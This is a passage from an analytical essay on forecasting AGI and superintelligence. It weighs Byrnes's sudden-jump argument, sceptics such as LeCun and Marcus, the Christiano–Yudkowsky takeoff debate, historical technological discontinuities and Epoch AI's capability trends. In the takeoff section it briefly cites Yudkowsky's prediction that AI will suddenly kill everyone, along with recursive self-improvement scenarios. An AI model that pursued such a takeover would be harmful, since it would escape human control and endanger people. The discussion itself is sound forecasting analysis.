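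He starts from the belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, but doesn't defend it in the essay. He gives fuller reasons for expecting the later jump.

Byrnes expects intelligence to have a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't yet found, for three reasons. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome. And humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, without evolving separately for each.

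He also thinks that people would notice such an algorithm only when it was nearly finished. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but then have trouble going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models couldn't, researchers would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares this with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it to play much better takes little more.

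After that, researchers could improve the system a lot by making it larger and faster and by copying it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers. Byrnes expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks and the whole jump to take no more than about two years. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be able to train and run a human-level system.

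That last claim is hard to believe. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte, storing them all would take 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times more than a gaming card has. Byrnes could be right if most of those connections are unnecessary, but nobody has shown that.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though no one has found it, because simple ideas, like wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. The example shows that such an oversight is possible, but far fewer people were competing to improve suitcases than are now trying to build better AI.

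### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people would build worse versions of a brain-like system before the good one. They might combine these versions with language models, so the new method would join the existing trend gradually. He expected the early versions to be so inefficient that they would need huge computers. He thought somebody with a large cluster should have a system that could automate much of AI research well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

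He also denied that a simple core leads to quick progress. The essentials of language models can be explained in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years of research to develop. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small improvements, so most parts of the brain's algorithm should have been useful on their own. If there are 20 important parts, researchers might find a few, build something impressive, and then need a long time to find the rest.

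Byrnes replied that partial versions would exist, but would do nothing that language models couldn't already do. He also doubted that mixing in imitation would help, because when you don't understand what someone says, you learn more by asking what they mean than by repeating it. A third commenter noted that a steam engine copied piece by piece from a finished one may not run until the last piece is in place, even though the original engineers had working engines all along.

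The steam engine comparison is a good answer to the argument from evolution, because researchers needn't rediscover the parts in the order those parts evolved. But the comparison doesn't show that the last missing part will be the one that matters.

How quickly superintelligence could follow the first human-level system also depends heavily on how much computation that system uses. Greenblatt estimated from the record of Go programs that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. If the first human-level system runs on one graphics card, any large company can supply 300 times as much computation the same day. But if it already fills the largest data centre, and physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, an increase of 30 to 300 times would take 2.7 to 4.5 years without better algorithms. Byrnes's sudden jump is plausible in the first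 case and much less so in the second.

By Greenblatt's estimates, sudden jumps in AI progress are unlikely but not negligible. He gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version, in which a small team with modest computers goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave about a 10% chance to a paradigm shift or algorithmic advance that brings at least two years' worth of progress at once, before AI can fully automate AI research.

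### What language models can change

On this view, progress in language models is evidence about one route to superintelligence. A simple formula shows how far that evidence goes:

P(AGI by 2035) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance that present methods and their successors are enough to reach AGI, a is the chance of AGI by 2035 if they are, and b is the chance if they aren't. Suppose a is 80% and b is 20%. Good results that raise p from 30% to 60% then raise the overall probability from 38% to 56%. If language models stall completely, p drops to zero and the overall probability falls to 20%. But the case that AGI will arrive eventually hardly changes, because it never depended on language models. This fits Astral Codex Ten's observation that the most distant forecasts now come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail.

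Language models can also affect b. They have brought in money, researchers and data centres that another method could use, and they may help researchers find that method. A crash in investment would have the opposite effect.

Cheaper computation also helps, whatever happens to language models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about what GPT-3 took to train and perhaps what a brain uses in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then try new methods at that scale. The commenter thought cheaper computation and growing investment alone wouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Another was more doubtful because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its main algorithm.

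### Can anyone test the view in advance?

The claim that superintelligence will come eventually is nearly impossible to refute, because it sets no deadline. Yudkowsky holds people who name dates to a stricter standard, saying they should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. His own view mainly implies that there will be little warning, perhaps two years or less.

The problem is worse for Byrnes. If he is right, a world two years from superintelligence may look just like one that is 30 years away, because in both the crucial research seems irrelevant. The absence of an impressive brain-like system is therefore almost no evidence against his view, though it doesn't support it either.

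Some parts of the view are easier to test. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, his main assumption would be much harder to defend. METR's time horizons have grown several times longer since he wrote the essay, so language models don't seem close to their limit, though a program can check most of the tasks METR uses.

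Investment is also evidence about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. Greenblatt argued that if progress is gradual, we should expect huge spending on AI before superintelligence, while the sudden-jump view gives almost no reason to expect any particular level of spending. He thought the spending that followed was about twice as likely under the gradual view. On that estimate, someone who had been 90% confident in a sudden jump should fall to about 82%, and someone at 50% to about 33%.

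Neuroscience could eventually provide the most direct evidence. Byrnes's forecast will look much stronger if researchers work out the cortical algorithm and find one compact method that learns well on small computers, while Greenblatt's gradual path will look more likely if they find 20 separate tricks that each help modestly. But on Byrnes's account, finding the compact method would nearly complete the work of building superintelligence, so the best evidence for his forecast might arrive too late to be much use as a warning.

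## The view that the inference is unsupported

Byrnes and Yudkowsky put little weight on trend lines but expect superintelligence for other reasons. Other critics hold that the progress from GPT-3 to today's systems gives no good reason to forecast superintelligence, since nobody has shown that one leads to the other. This is a claim about evidence, so a critic can accept it and still think that superintelligence is possible or even likely.

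### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s, programs could translate some simple sentences, and many researchers expected to manage the rest soon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation at the time, called this kind of optimism the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the phrase, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of it as a belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

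The monkey really does get nearer to the moon with every branch. A chart of its height would rise steadily until it reached the top, and nothing in the chart would show how tall the tree was. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point about real trends in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and gained too little. The earlier trend gave no warning of this. (Defenders of extrapolation can answer that total computing power kept growing, because engineers put more processors on each chip.)

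Bar-Hillel's best-known example shows how hard it is to apply the lesson. In 1960 he asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He was right about the programs of 1960, which relied on dictionaries and grammar rules, but language models now handle such sentences routinely. The early programs were a poor guide to how machines would translate, yet machines learned to do it by a method Bar-Hillel had not imagined.

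One way to tell whether an advance is a step towards a goal or a dead end is to see whether later work builds on it. Language models do fairly well on this test. Developers of reasoning models start with a model trained to predict text, and reinforcement learning works partly because that model already gets some answers right. GPT-3 was therefore a step towards o1. It doesn't follow that o1 is a step towards superintelligence, because each stage can build on the one before until the method stops producing improvements.

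Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people misjudge AI's progress partly because they rank tasks by how hard humans find them. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which she asked why computers could beat chess grandmasters but had less common sense than young children. She argued that chess should have been harder for computers than common sense if narrow and general intelligence lay on one continuum.

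This counts against Demski's ladder of school grades. A model that passes graduate exams may lack abilities that every graduate has, because examiners never needed to test for them. Mitchell also warns that the names researchers give to tests can mislead. By 2021 models had beaten human scores on several benchmarks of "reading comprehension" or "language understanding", but some did it by learning statistical shortcuts in the questions.

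Her argument also supports the other side. If common sense is harder for machines than chess, then machines that have gained a good deal of common sense since 2021 have made more progress than their exam results suggest. Shortcuts are also a less convincing explanation when an agent finishes a long software project than when it picks an answer from a passage.

Mitchell also doubts that intelligence can exist apart from a body, emotions and a sense of self. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought in humans draws on brain regions that handle perception and movement. This evidence is about human intelligence, and other kinds may work differently. It matters little for superintelligence if we define the term by what a system can do.

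### Predicting an idea nobody has had

Even if language models are a dead end, forecasters may expect researchers to find something better. Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) contains a well-known argument against expectations of this kind. Popper was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to predict the course of history. His reasoning was roughly:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
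2. Nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, in so far as it depends on new knowledge.

He defended the second premise by arguing that nobody can know today what we won't discover until tomorrow, because anyone who could state the discovery would already have made it.

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrates the argument with a conversation in the Stone Age. One man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The first man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. As premises and conclusion:

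1. To predict an invention, you have to say what it is.
2. If the invention is essentially a new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.
3. Once somebody has invented a thing, its invention no longer lies in the future.
4. So nobody can predict an invention that is essentially a new concept.

This argument works if "say what it is" means explaining how the invention works. But people can describe an invention by what it would do. A mathematician in 1700 could have predicted that somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing how. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, using concepts that nobody had in 1700. MacIntyre's forecaster could likewise have said that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. The two philosophers therefore rule out forecasting the content of a missing idea, but not forecasting that somebody will find one that does a certain job.

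Such a forecast may be unfounded even though it makes sense. For centuries people also tried to square the circle with a ruler and compass, until Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 that it was impossible. The task was as easy to describe as Fermat's, and a forecaster in 1700 couldn't have told from the descriptions which of the two could be done. Human-level intelligence is known to be possible because the brain produces it, as Chalmers's argument assumes. No known system is superintelligent, so a forecast of superintelligence needs further arguments, such as those of Genewein and colleagues about copying digital minds and speeding them up.

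Popper's argument applies more strongly to forecasts of dates. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove. How long a search takes depends on how much is left to discover, and researchers often don't know that until they have most of the answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans would need between 2 and 15 years to invent a missing research method. Because the method didn't exist yet, they had to judge by how long earlier problems had taken and hope that the next one would be similar.

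A sceptic who says that the missing idea is 50 years away is in the same position, because that is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder. Each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new:

- Early machines needed new hardware for each task.
- General-purpose computers needed only a new program.
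- Machine learning needed only a dataset and a suitable learning algorithm.
- Language models that follow instructions need only a description in plain English.

People who hold this view say that an unknown number of breakthroughs are still needed before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any human, one definition of AGI. They add that at every stage so far, researchers have been very bad at predicting how far the current method would go, what would come next and when.

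The ladder is a reasonable description of the past, and it supports their doubts about dates, because counting the rungs already climbed doesn't show how many are left. But there could be only one left. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which discusses their book *AI Snake Oil*, quotes them as saying that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". That is hard to reconcile with not knowing how tall the ladder is. A reader of their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, also pointed out that for a decade the experts' mistakes had mostly been underestimates.

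They do give a positive reason to expect slow progress. Much human knowledge is tacit, they argue, and beyond a certain point AI systems will have to learn from long interaction with people and the physical world. Their example is self-driving cars. Many companies had working prototypes by the late 2010s, but progress then slowed because cars had to encounter rare situations on real streets before anyone could train them to cope. This is a good reason to expect delays in medicine or management. It applies less to software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a system can practise millions of times.

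In June 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a system could improve greatly by generating its own practice only in exceptional areas, and they suggested code as one. That view has held up fairly well. They also wrote that language models tended to do badly on tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, but this soon became outdated. ARC-AGI-3 is one such test, and humans can solve every environment in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

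Their later work moves away from the question of when AGI will arrive. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear threshold and that AI's effects will depend on slow adoption, not on sudden breakthroughs. They may well be right about the economy, but slow adoption is not evidence that superintelligence is far off, because a company could have a superintelligent system long before most other companies had learned to use one.

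### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, makes a more specific complaint. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting words will never properly understand the physical world or plan in it. In talks in 2023 he added a mathematical argument. Suppose that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

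P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 have since undermined the argument. The formula predicts that models will do worse when they write more before answering, but these models tend to do better, because they can catch and correct some of their own mistakes. METR's measurements show that models still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, but the failure rate rises much less steeply with task length than the formula implies.

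Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's alternative, a world model. The system compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A second system acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had never seen. This is good evidence that the approach can teach a robot simple movements, but it is an open question whether it would also produce better scientists or programmers.

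In September 2026 LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. But he doesn't share Popper's doubts about predicting discoveries. At Davos in January 2025 he forecast that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system. If he is right, a new paradigm will arrive by about 2030, which is no later than many forecasts of AGI.

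### Marcus's objection

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) writes that investors have spent around half a trillion dollars on a premise he had long argued was unlikely to succeed. His headline claim that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI is true, but the leading companies were no longer relying on pure scaling by then, since o1 had come out five months earlier.

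Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks alone will always be unreliable when a problem differs from their training. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables as ordinary programs do. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argued that newer models had improved partly because they could write and run code, which is a symbolic tool.

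He has a point, but it supports his opponents' case as much as his own. If symbolic tools were what language models lacked, developers added them within a few years, with no pause in progress. That looks much more like the paradigm evolving than like a reason to expect a long delay.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander says LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer or the language model. In his reading, LeCun expects AGI to come from within deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Neither wants researchers to start from scratch, so even if they are right about language models, much of the work since 2010 could carry over.

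Marcus deserves credit for predictions that people can check. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 and listed five things that he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
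- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

Marcus offered Musk a bet that Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the tasks, but Musk didn't take it. The 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues describe comes close to the coding task, although translating a program is easier than writing one from a description. The kitchen task looks much further away. Under those terms, Marcus could lose without AI becoming general in his sense. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he was still disputing in September 2026 that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

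Another common objection concerns learning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, and that a large stock of slowly acquired skills can't replace it. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated how much this matters. One imagined an AI worker that kept learning on the job but needed 100 times as many lessons as a person. A colleague would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, which no office would tolerate. The same reader accepted that systems that learn nothing on the job might still automate a good deal of office work. The objection is stronger against superintelligence than against widespread automation, because outperforming a large organisation for years presumably requires learning from experience during that time.

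### What each side got wrong

Optimists and sceptics have both been making predictions since the 1950s. Mitchell collects many of the optimistic ones. On the sceptical side, Dreyfus made a claim about table tennis that Papert (1968) ridicules in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, though Papert may not give the fairest account of what Dreyfus meant.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
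| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1967, as Papert reports it: a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play table tennis | A robot at Bell Labs beat some human players in the 1980s |
| Shane Legg, 2008: AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s | Disputed |
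| *Business Insider*, 2016: 10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020 | Wrong by a wide margin |
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves when you push the table it stands on | Language models answered such questions correctly by early 2023 |

The optimists in the table mostly went wrong by expecting broad abilities too soon, and the sceptics by ruling out a particular ability that machines then acquired. Both sides were wrong about chess. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and he lost to a program two years later. Simon's chess prediction, which was due in 1967, came true three decades late.

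A sceptic's failed examples count more against the general view the more closely they were tied to it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models have a fundamental flaw, then sees them pass three tests that sceptics expected them to fail. Assume that models without the flaw would certainly pass. If models with the flaw would have only a 50% chance of passing each test, the probability that the flaw exists falls to 11%. If they would have a 90% chance, it falls only to 42%. LeCun's example of the pushed table should count for a good deal, because he offered it as a direct consequence of learning from text. The table tennis example provides almost no evidence about language models.

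The most systematic study of older forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction.

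Sceptics often cite results like these, and they are right that an expert's date deserves little trust on its own. But a history of failed dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, whether the real date is next year or in 300 years. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that the field today has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to learn whose judgement to trust. The study also gives no support to experts who confidently predict a late date.

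### Uncertainty allows early dates too

In his review of Bio Anchors on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accuses many critics of the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He says they notice that a forecast could be wrong, then act as if nothing unusual will happen. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction. Cotra's critics were right that her model was unreliable, but its largest error made her predicted date too late.

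*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a strong sceptical claim, that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is well under one in 1,000. Even one in 1,000, spread evenly over seven years, is a chance of about one in 7,000 a year. If that rate stayed the same, the average wait for AGI would be about 7,000 years. A defender of this estimate could reply that the chance is tiny now but will rise once researchers have solved certain problems. But that requires knowing that nobody will solve them by 2032, and a general doubt about predicting discoveries is no basis for knowing that.

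Commenters on Alexander's essay about new paradigms disagreed about who has the burden of proof. One sceptic wanted forecasters to explain why they weren't repeating the mistakes behind the many failed predictions of the past. Another reader replied that AI has improved on one measure after another, so sceptics should explain why that improvement would stop now. Both requests are reasonable when someone gives a confident number. Someone who says only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter has much less to explain, and commits Alexander's fallacy only if they go on to plan as if AGI were decades away.

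The opposite error is to assume that only one breakthrough is likely to remain because the number is unknown and could be one. Uncertainty alone can't justify forecasting superintelligence in 2030 any more than in 2100.

### What survives

The sceptics' objection to the simplest form of the inference still holds, because the record since GPT-3 can't show how many ideas are missing. The premise that links that record to superintelligence needs separate evidence.

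Attempts to name the missing ingredient have done worse. Well-informed people thought language models would be held back by a lack of common sense, by how little physical knowledge text contains and by an inability to recover from mistakes, but the models have overcome much of each problem. Learning from experience may be different, since it is a more basic change than the others and companies still freeze their models before release. But after these failures, a sceptic who is very confident in the next candidate needs to explain why it is more fundamental than the last.

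The objection should therefore make forecasts wider, but not necessarily later. Someone who expected superintelligence between 2029 and 2035 based on the trend alone should give more probability to the second half of the century and to the possibility that it never comes, but they have no reason to rule out 2030.

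## Do trends continue when the method changes?

When engineers replace the method behind a trend, performance may jump, start improving at a different rate, or continue much as before. How wide a forecast's range should be depends a good deal on which of these usually happens. Anyone who extends a trend line from today's language models to superintelligence assumes that a new method would leave the trend roughly unchanged.

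### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known debate about this took place online in September 2021, between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to develop training from human feedback at OpenAI. Christiano thought that important technologies improve gradually. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he argued that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that the more valuable it would be, the more people work on it. In a crowded field, others have already found the easy improvements, so a single clever idea rarely puts anyone far ahead.

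He therefore expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on programming well before AI transformed the world. He had also predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would have years of obvious warning.

Yudkowsky's answer was the first nuclear pile, which physicists built in a squash court in Chicago. In a pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, n generations multiply the number by

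k^n

In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. With k at 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about one 22,000th of its starting value after 10,000 generations. With k at 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky said that a pile that almost worked had existed an hour before the one that did. Similarly, the Wright brothers had no earlier aircraft that flew 80% slower. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which he thought had at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

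He predicted that the world economy would stay on its usual course until AI suddenly killed everyone. He expected laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI systems from speeding up growth much, and thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype from a neglected area of the field. Byrnes's later forecast of a sudden jump is similar.

Christiano replied that if some system could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps again after six months and again after three more. That is very fast, but it would build on a pace of research that people could already see.

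The nuclear pile is weaker support for Yudkowsky's view than it seems, because each generation of neutrons lasts only a fraction of a second. AI research also builds on its own results, but each round of experiments and training takes weeks or months. AI systems would have to shorten those rounds drastically before progress could cross the threshold in an hour. Yudkowsky expected AI to think thousands of times faster than people, but faster thinking wouldn't make the experiments run faster.

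Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises such as AlphaGo without having predicted them. Yudkowsky's central prediction was hard to bet on because it would come true only if the world ended. Yudkowsky conceded that 10% growth in the world economy, if clearly caused by AI, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one nearer-term event they disagreed about, which was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores, though neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the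 hardest.

Yudkowsky had given the medal twice the probability that the other forecaster had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by two to one. But the result is stronger evidence of fast progress than of sudden jumps, because Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold a year earlier.

### What happened in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence outside AI in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group collected inventions that might have caused sudden progress, found measures with historical data, extended each earlier trend and counted how many years early a new record arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years,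 a discontinuity of 95 years.

The researchers studied 38 trends. Twenty had a jump worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 had a jump that was both large (worth at least 100 years) and robust (the new record lay clearly outside the earlier trend). Ten events caused the large, robust jumps. The researchers treat these frequencies as an upper bound because they deliberately looked for trends they suspected of having jumps.

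The study includes both of Yudkowsky's engineering examples. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. This is the kind of break he had in mind, though it took a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

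The Wright Flyer is a better example for Christiano. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners averaged by 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aircraft improved for 16 years after the Flyer before one made the first non-stop crossing, at four times the speed of the fastest liner.

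The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because the speed of aircraft didn't matter until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks people watching rockets improve could have predicted it. A sudden effect can therefore have a gradual, visible cause, so both men could be partly right. AI systems might improve steadily at research for years with little effect, then become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

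Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. This is the most useful finding for forecasters, though she calls it a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers found a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. A forecaster who extended the old line would have been wrong by a growing amount every year, even after allowing for the initial jump.

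A burst of progress can also end. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 with a series of pyramids, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried not to favor technologies with discontinuities when choosing his sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia article. He found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. Twelve of the discontinuities looked big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the sample.

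For AI, Sempere raised this to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity. If there is to be one, he gives it a 2% chance of arriving each year. Together, these figures imply about a 5.5% chance within ten years. He says he based the adjustment on experience, not a principled method. He may also identify discontinuities too readily. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in only three, while Sempere had listed nearly all eight as plausibly having big ones.

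Such base rates may not apply to AI. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Rohin Shah said he would start with a probability of around 5% for a sudden, enormous impact and change it only for a specific reason, such as a bomb's use of entirely new physics. Rob Bensinger thought the general base rate was nearly irrelevant once you knew you were building something like a human mind. He compared using it to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

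Shah answered that he saw no reason to think brains differ in kind from neural networks. If he is right and AGI evolves from present methods, the history of ordinary industries is a reasonable guide, but in the case where forecasters would most like a guide, when AGI needs a paradigm shift, that history is a weaker one.

### Two bends in the record of AI

The pace of AI has changed at least twice. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), found that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months once deep learning took hold. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies computation by 64 and the new rate by about a million. Deep learning made large training runs worth paying for, so a change of method altered the trend in one of AI's main inputs.

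The results of those runs changed less abruptly. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. The chess record ends just as neural-network programs were beginning to compete with older ones, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the method changes.

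The later bend appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to compare models that have taken different tests. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, and s how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the results together. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through other models that have taken both. Since only the differences between c and d matter, the scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

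The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizons, which began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether these bends were real. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two separate straight lines predicted best, which suggests that progress shifted from one steady pace to a faster one rather than accelerating continuously.

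Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. But companies now put most of their effort into reasoning models, which may be part of the reason the others are improving more slowly.

The timing of reasoning models doesn't quite fit either. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the faster pace seems to have begun in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released an early version of o1, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend line. Human feedback is no better an explanation, because OpenAI had been using it since 2022.

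GPT-4 may have made the bend look sharper than it was. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, it launched far ahead of its rivals and led the index for about a year. The top score stayed flat during that time, and a line fitted through a flat year tends to bend where the flat part ends. After early 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and improvements came faster but were smaller. The earlier pace also depends on Epoch's scores from before 2023, which Epoch warns are very uncertain.

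Another change may have happened since. Globaia summarises a METR assessment from November 2026 as estimating that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. If it is right, the likely cause is AI's help with research, which would change who does the work but not the basic method.

### What algorithmic progress consists of

A trend in algorithms is easier to trust if it comes from many inventions. Researchers have reduced the computation needed to train language models by changing the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the choice and cleaning of data, and the balance between the model's size and the amount of training text. These gains multiply, so ten improvements that each raise efficiency by 20% reduce the computation needed by a factor of about six, and 55 reduce it by a factor of more than 22,000.

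That last figure is also the total gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, most of this gain accumulated steadily, and the transformer, the most famous invention of the period, contributed a modest part of it, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure those contributions by training small models, removing important innovations one at a time and recording how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. From published results, they estimated that others added less than another tenfold. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

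Most of the rest came from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with scale. Training models on more text relative to their size also gave a gain that grew with scale, while many other innovations gave about the same benefit at every size. Extrapolated to the largest models, the identified gains came to a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

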